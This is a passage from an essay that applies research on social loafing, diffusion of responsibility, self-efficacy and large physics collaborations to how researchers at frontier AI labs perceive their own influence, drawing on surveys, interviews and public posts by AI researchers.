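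Most of this is reassuring about AI labs. A lab can usually see who wrote a piece of code or ran an experiment, and many of its staff chose the work because they think it matters. But *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, lists men, people from Western societies and people who consider themselves better than average as more likely to loaf, and an American AI lab probably employs quite a few people who fit all three.

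The review also names the belief that one's contribution is dispensable as a cause of loafing, and measuring people's work doesn't necessarily fix that. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun showed why in a 1983 experiment in which people blew air through a mouthpiece. Weaker members of a group made less effort when the group's score was that of its best member, and stronger members made less effort when it was that of its worst. Competing to get an idea into a flagship model is more like the first case. A researcher who thinks her colleagues' proposals will always beat hers has a reason to stop trying, even if her manager can see all the work she does.

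*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016) used a task closer to research than shouting or blowing. In it, 47 teams of one to 32 people worked online to map the damage from a typhoon. The researchers estimated each person's hours of effort from the average time each kind of action took. People in the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier tasks. But the largest teams still did better than the same number of people working separately, because the gains from collaboration more than made up for the lost effort.

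### Why pay can hide a weak sense of impact

Karau and Williams explained loafing with a formula that treats effort as a product:

effort = expectancy × instrumentality × value

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks trying harder is to improve their own work. Value is how much they care about the result. Instrumentality connects the two and depends on three conditions: their work has to improve the group's performance, that performance has to change the outcome, and the outcome has to bring something they want.

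Researchers who believe they are insignificant don't expect their work to affect the lab's performance, while those who believe the outcome is inevitable don't expect the lab's performance to affect how AI turns out. The motive depends on these two expectations multiplied together, so either belief is enough to remove it.

A strong sense of mission can keep people working at odds that would discourage other people. Suppose a researcher is confident that she can finish a new safety test. She thinks the test has a 1% chance of changing the lab's next model, and that the model has a 50% chance of affecting how AI turns out. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that her test affects how AI turns out. That would be too low to motivate her if the reward were small, but it may be plenty if she thinks billions of lives are at stake.

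Money can also motivate a researcher to work hard. Her bonus depends on what her manager thinks of her work, whether or not it affects anything outside the company. Someone paid $2 million a year may work 70 hours a week even if she is convinced that her work changes nothing. Long hours at a frontier lab are therefore weak evidence that its researchers feel influential, and a study that measured only effort would miss a decline in their sense of contribution.

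Shares are a weaker incentive than they look. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees owned the whole company equally, an employee who added $1 million to its value would gain about $190. Shares may make people feel they belong to the company, but a reward that small shouldn't make them feel that the next experiment depends on them.

### Claiming more than 100%

People in large groups can also overestimate how much they contributed. *Incipient Social Groups*, a study of how small groups form within crowds, mentions research on this by Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley. In 2016, they reported asking people who had co-written academic papers, and business students in study groups, how much of the work they had done. Group members overclaim when their shares add up to more than 100%, as when four people each claim 30%. The larger the group, the more its members overclaimed.

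This is probably because people remember their own work in detail and overlook much of what others did, and there is more to overlook in a larger group. The bias was smaller when people were first asked to think about their colleagues' contributions. The groups studied were far smaller than a lab, and an employee of a company with thousands of people is unlikely to forget that the others exist. But she may well overestimate her part in a 12-person team while feeling that the team makes no difference to the company.

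### Who calls for help?

In 1964, a newspaper reported that 38 people had seen or heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping her. The report was wrong, but it led John Darley and Bibb Latané to run a well-known psychology experiment, published in 1968. Students sat alone in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Then one of the other participants, actually a recorded voice, seemed to have an epileptic seizure.

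Among students who thought nobody else could hear the voice, 85% went for help before it cut out. When they thought one other person could hear, 62% did, and when they thought four others could, 31% did. Darley and Latané attributed this to "diffusion of responsibility," in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. The students who stayed in their rooms were often visibly upset, so indifference is a poor explanation.

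Even so, a victim could be almost exactly as likely to get help with five witnesses as with one. If five students each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. An AI lab likewise needs only one employee to report a dangerous result, as long as someone listens.

In another, more worrying experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two strangers who had been told to ignore it. The strangers' calm made the smoke seem harmless. In a lab where everyone has seen alarming test results and carried on working, a new employee might reasonably conclude that such results are normal.

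Later studies suggest that the bystander effect is weaker in serious emergencies. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,000 participants, found that other people's presence made less difference when the situation was clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues later examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and someone was more likely to help when more people were there.

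Labs can also assign responsibility in advance, as OpenAI does when its monitoring system pages particular people about an alert. This is harder for a problem that develops slowly, such as a test that everyone suspects is too easy, because nothing triggers an alert and nobody is assigned to respond. Unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who couldn't hear one another's reactions, staff can ask whether their colleagues are worried too.

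Diffusion of responsibility is related to the problem of many hands, which makes it hard for outsiders to decide whom to blame. But diffusion of responsibility is psychological, and it affects people before anything has gone wrong, when one of them could still prevent it.

### Believing that one can do something

The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea of self-efficacy in 1977, defining it as people's belief that they can carry out the actions needed to get a result. He distinguished it from an outcome expectation, the belief that those actions will produce the result. A researcher may be sure she can build a good lie detector for language models but doubt that her employer would ever use it. Encouragement would do little for her, because she already believes in her ability.

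Bandura later argued that these two beliefs predict how people respond when their efforts fail. People who doubt both themselves and the system tend to give up, while those who are confident in themselves but find the system unresponsive are more likely to protest or take their efforts elsewhere. The second description fits highly skilled AI researchers fairly well, though Bandura's theory was about people in general and he had no data on AI researchers.

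Albert Bandura thought the strongest source of self-efficacy was succeeding at something difficult. Watching similar people succeed and being encouraged also help, but less. At an AI lab, succeeding usually requires compute, so a team that waits three months for chips may lose some of its confidence.

People with high self-efficacy perform better at work. In 1998, Alexander Stajkovic and Fred Luthans found an average correlation of 0.38 across 114 studies, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance. But much of this correlation may exist because good performance makes people confident. In 2013, Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo reviewed studies that followed the same people over time. Past performance predicted confidence much better than confidence predicted later performance, and confidence predicted almost nothing once they allowed for steady improvement. So managers who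 try to raise confidence directly may not get much better research. The finding also suggests that researchers who stop feeling effective may have noticed a real decline in their effectiveness.

Collective efficacy is a group's shared belief in what it can achieve together. Groups with more of it tend to perform better, with a correlation of about 0.35 in a 2009 review by Stajkovic and colleagues. An employee can believe strongly in what her group can achieve while doubting her own influence. Probably few of the people who signed the lab employees' letter before the 2026 pauses thought their own signature would be decisive.

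### Telling people whom they help

Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied a simpler way to make people feel that their work matters. The first experiment, which he published with Campbell and other colleagues in 2007, took place at a call centre that raised money for a university. Some callers briefly met a student who had received a scholarship, others read and discussed a letter from him, and the rest had no contact with him. A month later, the callers who had met him were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money. The other two groups hadn't improved.

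Grant reported three more field experiments in *The significance of task significance* (2008). In *Is purpose really an effective motivator?*, Pink quotes a description of the first. Some callers read stories by people the scholarships had helped, others read about what employees gained from the job, such as money and skills, and a third group read nothing. Weekly pledges rose from 9 to 23 among callers who read the scholarship stories and stayed about the same in the other groups.

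In the second experiment, lifeguards at a community recreation centre who read about other lifeguards rescuing swimmers worked 43% more hours a month, and their supervisors rated their efforts to keep swimmers safe 21% higher, according to Grant (2013). Knowledge at Wharton's *Could a simple five-minute interaction with another person dramatically increase your weekly productivity?* reports that lifeguards who read about the personal benefits of the job did not change their hours. The rescue stories worked by making the lifeguards feel that they had more effect on other people and that those people valued them.

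These effects are very large for a few minutes of reading, which is a reason for caution. Each experiment had only a few dozen people, and the results don't fit together perfectly, since reading a beneficiary's letter had no effect in 2007 but reading beneficiaries' stories more than doubled pledges in 2008. In the third field experiment, the effect was stronger for new callers who cared a lot about helping others.

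Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. Grant describes an experiment by Nicola Bellé in which nurses assembled surgical kits. Those who met a health worker who would use the kits worked 64% longer than a control group and made 15% fewer errors. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner ran a much larger test, published in 2013, with about 2,500 online workers who labelled medical images. Workers told they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers were somewhat more likely to take the job and labelled more images, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the call-centre study.

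Chandler and Kapelner also told some workers that their labels would be thrown away, and those workers did less accurate work. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec had found something similar in 2008, when they paid students a little less for each successive Lego figure they built. Students built about 11 figures on average when the finished ones stayed on the desk, but only about 7 when they could see the experimenter taking each one apart as they built the next. A researcher whose competent work never makes it into the flagship model may feel like the students whose figures were taken apart.

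Frontier labs can easily use these findings, since a company with hundreds of millions of users can always find someone its model has helped. This works better for people who build products than for safety researchers, because nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in an accident that was prevented. Lifeguards have the same difficulty on most days, which may be why stories of actual rescues helped them. The nearest equivalent at a lab would be a detailed account of a dangerous behaviour that a particular team's test caught before release.

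A lab could also use such stories to make people feel influential when they aren't. The stories changed how much a lifeguard's job seemed to matter, not how many swimmers a lifeguard could save in an hour. In the call centre, the feeling led to more money for scholarships, which partly justified it. If a researcher works harder on something the company doesn't intend to use, the extra work won't justify the feeling in the same way.

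A mission, like a story, can help people see their work as a contribution. Andrew Carton's 2018 study of NASA's archives describes how staff on the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people at its peak, came to see small jobs as part of landing on the moon. Carton credits President Kennedy with reducing several vague aspirations to one concrete goal with a deadline, and with pointing out the steps towards it. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is less concrete, and an engineer would have trouble saying how much a week's work had advanced it.

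### Physics papers with 5,000 authors

In 2015, the two largest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, many more than Google's Gemini 2.5 report, and 24 of its 33 pages listed them and their institutions. Particle physicists have had long author lists for decades, so they have had time to find ways of coping.

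Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compared particle physics with molecular biology, where researchers still mostly had their own projects and published under their own names. She had been observing physicists at CERN since 1987, taping their meetings and interviewing them. In an earlier article from the same fieldwork, *How Superorganisms Change* (1995), she compared a physics experiment to a colony of bees and wrote of the "erasure" of the individual as the one who knows things. The experiment as a whole produces the knowledge, and a physicist who presents it speaks for the group.

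The way physicists shared out conference talks illustrates her point. Conference organisers invited the experiment, and the group then chose a speaker, who might not have worked on the result at all. The choice depended on how many talks a person had already given, whether they needed to be seen because they were looking for a job, and sometimes whether the conference was in their home country. At one meeting in 1991, the organiser handed round a list of everyone who had given a talk in the past four years so that the group could set priorities.

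Knorr Cetina also describes several things that probably keep physicists attached to the work, even though their chances of individual credit seem poor. One is the detector, a machine several storeys high. Physicists spend years on a particular part of it, and their expertise and reputation are tied to that part. They can point to a component they built, even if their names are among thousands on the paper. They told Knorr Cetina that they live with the detector for so long that they "love" it.

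Physicists also talk about the experiment constantly, in progress meetings, at lunch and on the bus, so everyone can see roughly where their own part fits. Large decisions often seem to emerge from the progress reports without anyone giving an order. When a group's technology loses to a rival design, its members usually stay and work on the winner, because they have watched the evidence build up. Knorr Cetina adds that a design sometimes loses because its supporters had too few people or too little money to test it properly. AI researchers can similarly lose an argument because they lack the chips to test their ideas.

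In particle physics, informal reputation provides much of the recognition that authorship provides elsewhere. A 2008 report by the commission on particles and fields of the international physics union (IUPAP) accepted that publication lists and journal rankings no longer work for judging individuals in the field. Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN for a 2006 article on the meaning of authorship and for *When Authorship Isn't Enough* (2008). Since a name on the author list shows little more than membership, employers rely on reference letters and word of mouth. Physicists therefore have to impress the colleagues who see their work, and those whose essential work goes unseen can lose out.

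Nearly two decades after the physics union's report, younger physicists still think the system is unfair to some of them. The *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025) calls for more recognition of "service work", the technical tasks that keep an experiment running but seldom lead to a publication of one's own. It suggests CVs that describe in words what a person did. It also recommends putting more young researchers in leadership, but warns that those on short contracts may have to make decisions affecting senior colleagues who will later review their job applications.

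None of this measures how much physicists feel they contribute. Knorr Cetina interpreted a few experiments at one laboratory, and she met only the people who had stayed. She points out that physicists, unlike honeybees, can leave for more solitary work and may earn more elsewhere. Some of those who minded being one of so many had presumably left.

### How an AI lab differs from a detector

AI labs could easily copy some of the physicists' methods. A lab can give each team responsibility for part of the system and name the people who did the work in internal reports, even when the public author list doesn't show who did what. Regular reports on what happened to each proposal would also help, especially for researchers whose ideas never got beyond the small model.

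Others depend on conditions that labs don't have. A detector can last for 20 years, while a lab replaces its flagship model within months, so researchers have less time to grow fond of a component. In the experiments Knorr Cetina studied, physicists came from independent institutes and cooperated without a legal contract or much hierarchy. A lab's executives can cancel a project and dismiss its staff. Labs also have commercial secrets to protect, which makes it harder for people to hear what their colleagues are doing.

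The most important difference is in what people want from the work. Physicists in a collaboration mostly agree on the goal of measuring something correctly, and anyone who helped build the detector has helped achieve it. AI researchers often disagree with their employer about how fast to go or what to release. A researcher can know that her code is in the model and still feel that she has no influence over what it does to the world. Recognition would strengthen her sense of contribution, but her sense of impact would depend on whether anyone listened to her objections.

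Labs are in a good position to study this because they routinely run experiments. Each quarter, they could tell a random half of their teams exactly how the company had used their work, then ask everyone how much they thought their own work mattered. Comparing the answers with what each team's work had changed would show whether the feedback made people's judgement more accurate or only made them feel better.

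## What do AI researchers say about their own influence?

No published study seems to have asked researchers at frontier labs how much difference they think their own work makes. The closest evidence is a set of interviews with AI developers conducted before ChatGPT's release, two surveys of mostly academics, and a journalist's off-the-record conversations with people at the labs. A few researchers have also written or spoken publicly about how much control they feel they have.

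### Sixty-four developers with mixed feelings

In her Boston College doctoral dissertation, *Creating Artificial Intelligence*, Lydia Paine Hagtvedt (2019) asked how people keep working on something they think could do harm. She interviewed 64 AI developers and five executives and looked for patterns in how they talked about the future of their work.

All the developers expected both good and bad results. They hoped to advance science and free people from dull work, and they worried about weapons, malfunctioning systems and lost jobs. They also found it hard to predict what their own programs would do. One compared the work to driving home at night, when the headlights reach only 30 feet ahead. Hagtvedt calls this mixture of positive and negative thoughts and feelings ambivalence, and she found that the developers dealt with it in two ways.

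Some developers treated the possible harm as remote from themselves, which psychologists call psychological distance. Bob, as the dissertation calls him, said that security and fairness needed attention, "but it's probably by someone else". Sean thought strong AI was so far off that there was little to fear yet. Matthew felt only slightly guilty about automation because it would displace few workers at a time. Dennis admitted that his work was "one more brick" in building autonomous robots, which armies could use, but said that if scientists stopped for that reason, they would have to stop doing science. These developers enjoyed their jobs and saw no need to limit what they built.

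Most of the developers, 46 of the 64, imagined the possible harms in detail, which made them feel worse for a while, and then set limits on their own work. Thomas refused to join a defence project that counted cars in aerial photographs, because he could easily guess why somebody might want the count. Alan, who was building a program that designs video games, made it wait for human artists so that it couldn't replace them. After Christopher saw an AI tool fail to recognise a person of colour, he decided that more people should check a system before its release. Adam moved into AI safety research after a long struggle over whether his work was doing any good. Once they set these limits, the developers felt more in control and could enjoy the work again.

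People who think their choices change nothing have little reason to set limits on their own work, so Hagtvedt's result counts against the idea that AI developers generally feel powerless. But she studied how the limits made people feel, not what the limits achieved. Thomas kept out of a car-counting project he disliked, but if another programmer took it on, the customer got the same software. Alan had a better claim to have changed something, because he designed his system so that anyone who copied it from his papers would also get one that depended on people.

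The figure of 46 out of 64 describes Hagtvedt's interviewees and isn't an estimate for the whole profession. She found most of them by asking each interviewee to introduce her to colleagues, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another. She tried to correct for this by asking for colleagues with different views.

The bigger problem is that the work has changed since Hagtvedt did her interviews. AI organisations then had few norms about the consequences of their products, and many developers could decide for themselves what to build and how to test it. An engineer who now improves one part of a flagship model can still turn down a project, but she can't delay the whole model to wait for an artist.

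### Do researchers think AI is inevitable?

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers, and analysed answers from 4,260. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, but the team did not define it. The question also gave no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out, so someone who expects AGI centuries from now could have agreed.

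An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its main findings. That somewhat overstates the 51% result. The question was also narrower than whether AI will take the same course whatever anyone does. A researcher can be certain that somebody will build AGI and still think its safety depends on who builds it and how.

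Some respondents probably held a view like this. Two-thirds (67%) agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. Since 51% and 67% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. If the two opinions were unrelated, about a third would have. But respondents who held creators responsible didn't necessarily feel influential themselves, because they may have been thinking of companies and their executives.

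Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and they tended to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew. Across the whole sample, 29% wanted the fastest possible development and about 40% didn't. So for many researchers, "inevitable" may express optimism rather than resignation. The belief that AI will follow the same course with or without them is discouraging only if they want a different one.

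When the team asked respondents what worried them most about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable mentioned existential risk or the problem of aligning AI with human values, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. The latter group was more likely to mention hype, by 10% to 2%.

Nearly a quarter of the answers to that question were about how people use AI, including crime, careless use and overuse. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. A researcher who thinks this way could feel very effective in the laboratory but expect little say over the results outside it.

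Hardly any respondents named their own lack of resources as their greatest worry. About 4% named the concentration of power in a few companies, and 0.6% named costs, including one who wrote that only big, rich organisations could afford the GPUs. But respondents could give only one main worry, and the question was about AI, not their careers. On a separate question, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

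These results are better evidence about academics than about researchers at frontier labs. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry and government. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers the team used were 4.3% of those invited, and people with strong opinions about AI were presumably more likely to reply. The survey also came before reasoning models, which may have changed some researchers' minds about AGI.

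O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other surveys. In one, Luye Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% of them as seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the proportion among the public. Mixed feelings seem common among AI scientists, though less widespread than in Hagtvedt's interviews. In the other survey, 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them apparently thought the field still needed new ideas, which would leave plenty for researchers to do. AI has improved a great deal since then, and some of them may have changed their minds.

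### Is compute what holds researchers back?

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked AI researchers in the United States about resources. Their survey, reported in *Resource Democratization*, ran mostly in June 2022 and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

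Respondents were asked about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Respondents had a reason to rate talent highly, since some of that talent was their own.

Another question is harder to dismiss in this way because it made respondents choose between hiring people and buying compute. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy more or better compute. They also said they had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, though 43%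 had never rejected one for that reason.

Respondents also said what they thought had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor was important.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
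| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

In 2022, these researchers expected their ideas to matter more and compute to matter less. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and labs have kept adding compute very quickly. Better methods and data may have contributed even more to progress than compute, so the forecast about algorithms could still turn out right.

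University researchers reported using about as many GPU hours as people in industry on their most compute-intensive project, though Gelles and colleagues note that the academics' chips may have been slower. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they weren't significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions. People who already used a lot of compute worried most.

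This makes sense if people judge their resources by the work they are trying to do. A researcher who tests ideas on eight chips doesn't feel limited by not having 100,000, but one who studies how large models behave constantly does. The average can therefore hide a serious problem for the second group, which is probably larger now than in 2022.

Researchers who study language saw the biggest change. Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 of them about shifts in the field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The interviewees described a familiar cycle in which most people adopt a new method at once, but also unprecedented changes, including in the software that everyone depends on. In *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, a 2025 oral history in Quanta Magazine, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania recalled trying GPT-3 and feeling that he could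 recreate in a month work that had taken his doctoral students five years.

It must be painful to watch years of work become so easy to reproduce, and Sutton's account of computer chess suggests that this happens to AI researchers regularly. The work can still have an effect, because researchers can inherit tests, data and well-posed questions from a method nobody uses any more. But this influence is hard to see, and a doctoral student can't easily point to it in a job interview.

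David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. He said that for some of them, academic work feels "less relevant if you don't have model access". Some company employees have little more access than academics do, so part of this feeling may come from an overly rosy idea of life in industry.

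Academics can still do a lot without access to the newest model. Gelles and colleagues point to several cases where researchers later reproduced an industry result more cheaply or with a smaller model. This work helps people understand AI and lets more of them use it, but the researchers are still following a direction a company chose. Whether that feels like influence probably depends on whether they wanted to choose the direction or to find out how the technology works.

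### Off the record at the frontier labs

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, got closer to the people who build frontier models than either survey did. She described her conversations with them to host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. She said she spoke with researchers from the labs for about an hour each and asked for their broad views on AI. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers, and all spoke off the record.

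Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, and almost all of them said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. She said it wasn't uncommon for lab researchers to believe there was about a 10% chance that AI would kill everybody, and she then asked why they were building it.

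Probably the most common answer was that the benefits would be worth the risk. These researchers hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods, and lives of leisure for people who no longer had to work. But Sun also found "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", including a belief that somebody was bound to build superintelligence. She summed up the attitude towards rival labs as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it."

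In Sun's account, people who thought the arrival of powerful AI was beyond their control often said they could still help make it safer or better for people by taking part. They often added that they might as well secure a financial stake in the future too.

These beliefs are compatible only up to a point. If one researcher can make a model noticeably safer, then it matters who builds the model, and AI's course isn't fixed in the way that matters most. If she can't, the hope of making AI go better is no longer a reason for her to stay. Holding both beliefs is also very convenient for someone with a well-paid job at a lab, because together they justify keeping it. The beliefs may still be true, but people who benefit from them have a motive not to examine them closely.

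Qureshi suggested that some of this might be posturing or edgy humour. Sun agreed that some of it was exaggerated, but said she took it seriously because it affected where people chose to work. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley had told her that about half the cohort were graduating early to take jobs at AI labs. Sun thinks many young people fear that anyone without shares in frontier AI will have no economic power later. The Berkeley figure is second-hand, and high salaries would attract plenty of students even without this fear.

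Sun doesn't share her interviewees' determinism. She thinks so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs affect very large decisions. One of her examples is DeepMind's early funding. Venture capitalists avoided the company because it had no product or business plan, but Luke Nosek, of the investment firm Founders Fund, backed it largely because he believed AGI was possible. Another example is the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols because they wanted networks in different countries to be able to communicate.

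These are good examples of individuals making a difference, but Nosek controlled a lot of money and the internet's designers were there at the start. A researcher who joins a lab as employee number 4,000 is in a much weaker position. Sun's argument is strongest for the people who lead the labs and the few researchers companies will pay almost anything to hire.

Her interviews are valuable because people could speak without worrying about their employers. For the same reason, nobody else can check them. She gives no counts, so "pretty broad" could mean a third of the people she spoke to or nearly all of them. She also chose some interviewees from her own social circle in San Francisco, where opinions about AI spread quickly.

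In 2019, the developers in Hagtvedt's study could distance themselves from possible harm by saying that powerful AI was a long way off. Staff at a frontier lab in 2026 can hardly say that, and Sun's findings suggest that many now point to their competitors instead. The two groups are too different to prove that people swapped one reason for the other, but such a swap would help explain why determinism is so common at companies that talk constantly about who is ahead. According to Qureshi's summary, Sun also spent weeks interviewing people in China and called the attitude there "techno-determinist pragmatism", so the rivals Americans name most often may think in much the same way.

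### "If I don't feel any control"

In 2024, an OpenAI employee who posts on social media as roon publicly expressed the determinist view. He advised people not to worry about when AGI would arrive, because it was outside their control. He wrote that it would arrive even if he, Altman and half of his colleagues died, and added, "If I don't feel any control everyone else certainly shouldn't." *Read the Roon*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the argument that followed.

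Several people replied that this was wrong about OpenAI. One of them, Simeon, claimed that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable, that OpenAI was more than a year ahead, and that any one of them could change the timeline. Tolga Bilge partly agreed with roon. He thought that if OpenAI paused, a less responsible company would take its place, and concluded that governments should step in. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, thanked roon for his honesty but later accused him of giving up his agency because it was less frightening than using it.

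Simeon and Bilge agreed that people could change what happened, but disagreed about which people. Simeon's view would mean that an individual engineer could slow AI down by leaving, while Bilge's would mean that the engineer would do better to lobby for a law. Simeon gave no evidence for his figure of 200, though it is similar to the insiders' guesses about how few people can build a leading model.

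Roon's reply to Leahy was much milder than his first post. He said that Leahy was obviously not powerless and should do what he could for his cause. Most people, he said, have no idea whether AGI will be ruinous and shouldn't spend their lives worrying about it. His own rule was to find his duty and do it "without fretting about the outcome". He also said that when he had worried about releasing a model, he had contacted OpenAI's leadership to try to influence them, and that each time he "was wrong to worry".

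So the employee who said he felt no control had tried more than once to exert some. Perhaps he meant that he couldn't stop AGI from arriving but could affect how OpenAI released its products, which is close to the view Sun later heard at the labs. We can't tell whether his messages changed anything. His worries may have been mistaken, leaving nothing to change, or the leadership may have been good at reassuring him.

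Thezvi thought roon's advice was good for people who have no influence over AI and bad for those who do, but people have to decide which group they are in. Roon assumed that if an OpenAI employee felt no control, outsiders must have even less. That doesn't follow, because a senator's aide or a safety campaigner may have ways of affecting AI that an engineer doesn't, and how much control people feel isn't a very good measure of their influence.

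### Smooth curves and small steps

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, also expects no single breakthrough to change everything. In October 2025, he told Patel that he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the figures for economic growth and couldn't find it. Each had spread so gradually that the economy kept growing at about the same rate, and he expected the same of AI. He called AI's contribution to building better AI "business as usual", since engineers had always used the latest software to write the next.

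Patel disagreed. He pointed out that growth had risen from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and argued that billions of artificial workers could cause another jump. Karpathy said he could be persuaded either way. Even if Karpathy is right about growth, we can infer little from that about whether researchers matter. A smooth growth curve can be the sum of thousands of people's efforts, and two countries can grow at 2% a year while using AI in very different ways.

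Karpathy's experience at Tesla is more relevant to how researchers feel about their work. He described progress there as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of effort. Over 1,000 car trips, the step from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, the step to 99.9% prevents nine more, and the next step prevents less than one. His team got through two or three nines in about five years.

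Someone who joins such a project late may work as hard as the first engineers and see a hundredth of the improvement. But the company may be unable to sell the car without that last improvement, so her work could be as necessary as theirs. Developers of a language model that already does most things well may be in a similar position, particularly if they are trying to remove rare but dangerous behaviour. They could feel they have less impact just when mistakes start to matter more.

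### High stakes and little control

Felix Hill, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote about the stresses of working in AI after ChatGPT in *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* (2024). He said industrial researchers had dreamed of doing something that affected their employer's profits, but expected it perhaps once in a decade. Now, he wrote, a small and probably short-lived change in a language model's performance could move a company's value by billions of dollars.

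At the same time, Hill found it hard to do scientific work that made a difference to the models. Leading researchers were repeating Sutton's lesson that scale was nearly all that mattered. Hill was sure that important innovations were still possible, but thought finding them would often mean training the largest models repeatedly under different conditions, which even the largest companies couldn't afford. For a mere research scientist, he wrote, the problem could feel "soul-destroyingly intractable". He thought this was difficult for people in industry who were used to teams of five to ten, and worse for academics.

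Publication used to give researchers some control over what became of their ideas. Most of the researchers Hill had talked to agreed that publishing was a critical part of their careers. But a minor trick that improved a language model had become a potential advantage over competitors, so a company might prefer to keep it secret. As a result, he wrote, researchers "frequently have no sense of the destiny of their own ideas".

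Hill's essay shows why a researcher can become more important to a company while feeling that she has less impact. Her work may be worth a fortune to her employer, but she may not feel that the result is hers if she can't choose the problem, run the experiment or publish the answer. High stakes don't make up for this, and may make it harder to bear. Hill still called AI research a wonderful and fulfilling profession, and wrote the essay partly to encourage colleagues to talk about stress.

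This is one person's account, and he didn't try to estimate how many others felt the same. At least one stranger, Elisa G. de Lope, recognised much of it. She is a machine-learning researcher who had moved from a university to an industrial laboratory, and she posted her response, *On the weight of AI*, under the name elisagdelope. She had expected industry to be free of the pressure to publish that she knew from academia, but found an intense drive to be first and best there. In universities, she wrote, papers had become a currency to exchange for jobs, grants and time on GPUs. Asking a question and testing it felt almost irrelevant to her when scale seemed to win anyway.

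Her summary of Hill's argument is also more pessimistic than the original. She says that research on language models requires almost no innovation beyond scale. Hill attributed this view to leading researchers, then said that substantial innovation was surely possible. The difference is small, but discouraging ideas probably often spread through a field in this way, as each person leaves out a qualification.

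### Who is missing?

Most people who work at frontier labs are missing from this evidence. The surveys reached mainly academics, and it isn't clear how many of the respondents from industry had worked on a frontier model. In the Georgetown survey, only 84 people said they worked for a company with more than 500 employees, and many such companies have never trained a leading model. Sun talked to frontier researchers, but readers can't know how many, which labs they came from or how senior they were.

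Chinese researchers are also badly under-represented. Only 8% of the UCL respondents who named a country worked in China, and the survey was in English. It would be useful to know whether engineers at DeepSeek, who have far fewer chips than their American competitors, feel their ideas matter more as a result.

None of these studies set out to include the people who write and grade training examples, often as contractors. If data matters as much as the research on training suggests, these workers may considerably affect how models behave. They are unlikely to hear about their effect, and they are rarely interviewed publicly.

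Researchers who speak about their own influence are not a representative sample, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the evidence. Engineers who are satisfied with their jobs have little reason to write essays about them, which would make researchers look more troubled than they are. But researchers who think nothing they say will make a difference may not bother to answer a survey about the future of AI, which would make the group look more hopeful. Anyone who has talked an employer out of a dangerous release may have to keep it confidential.

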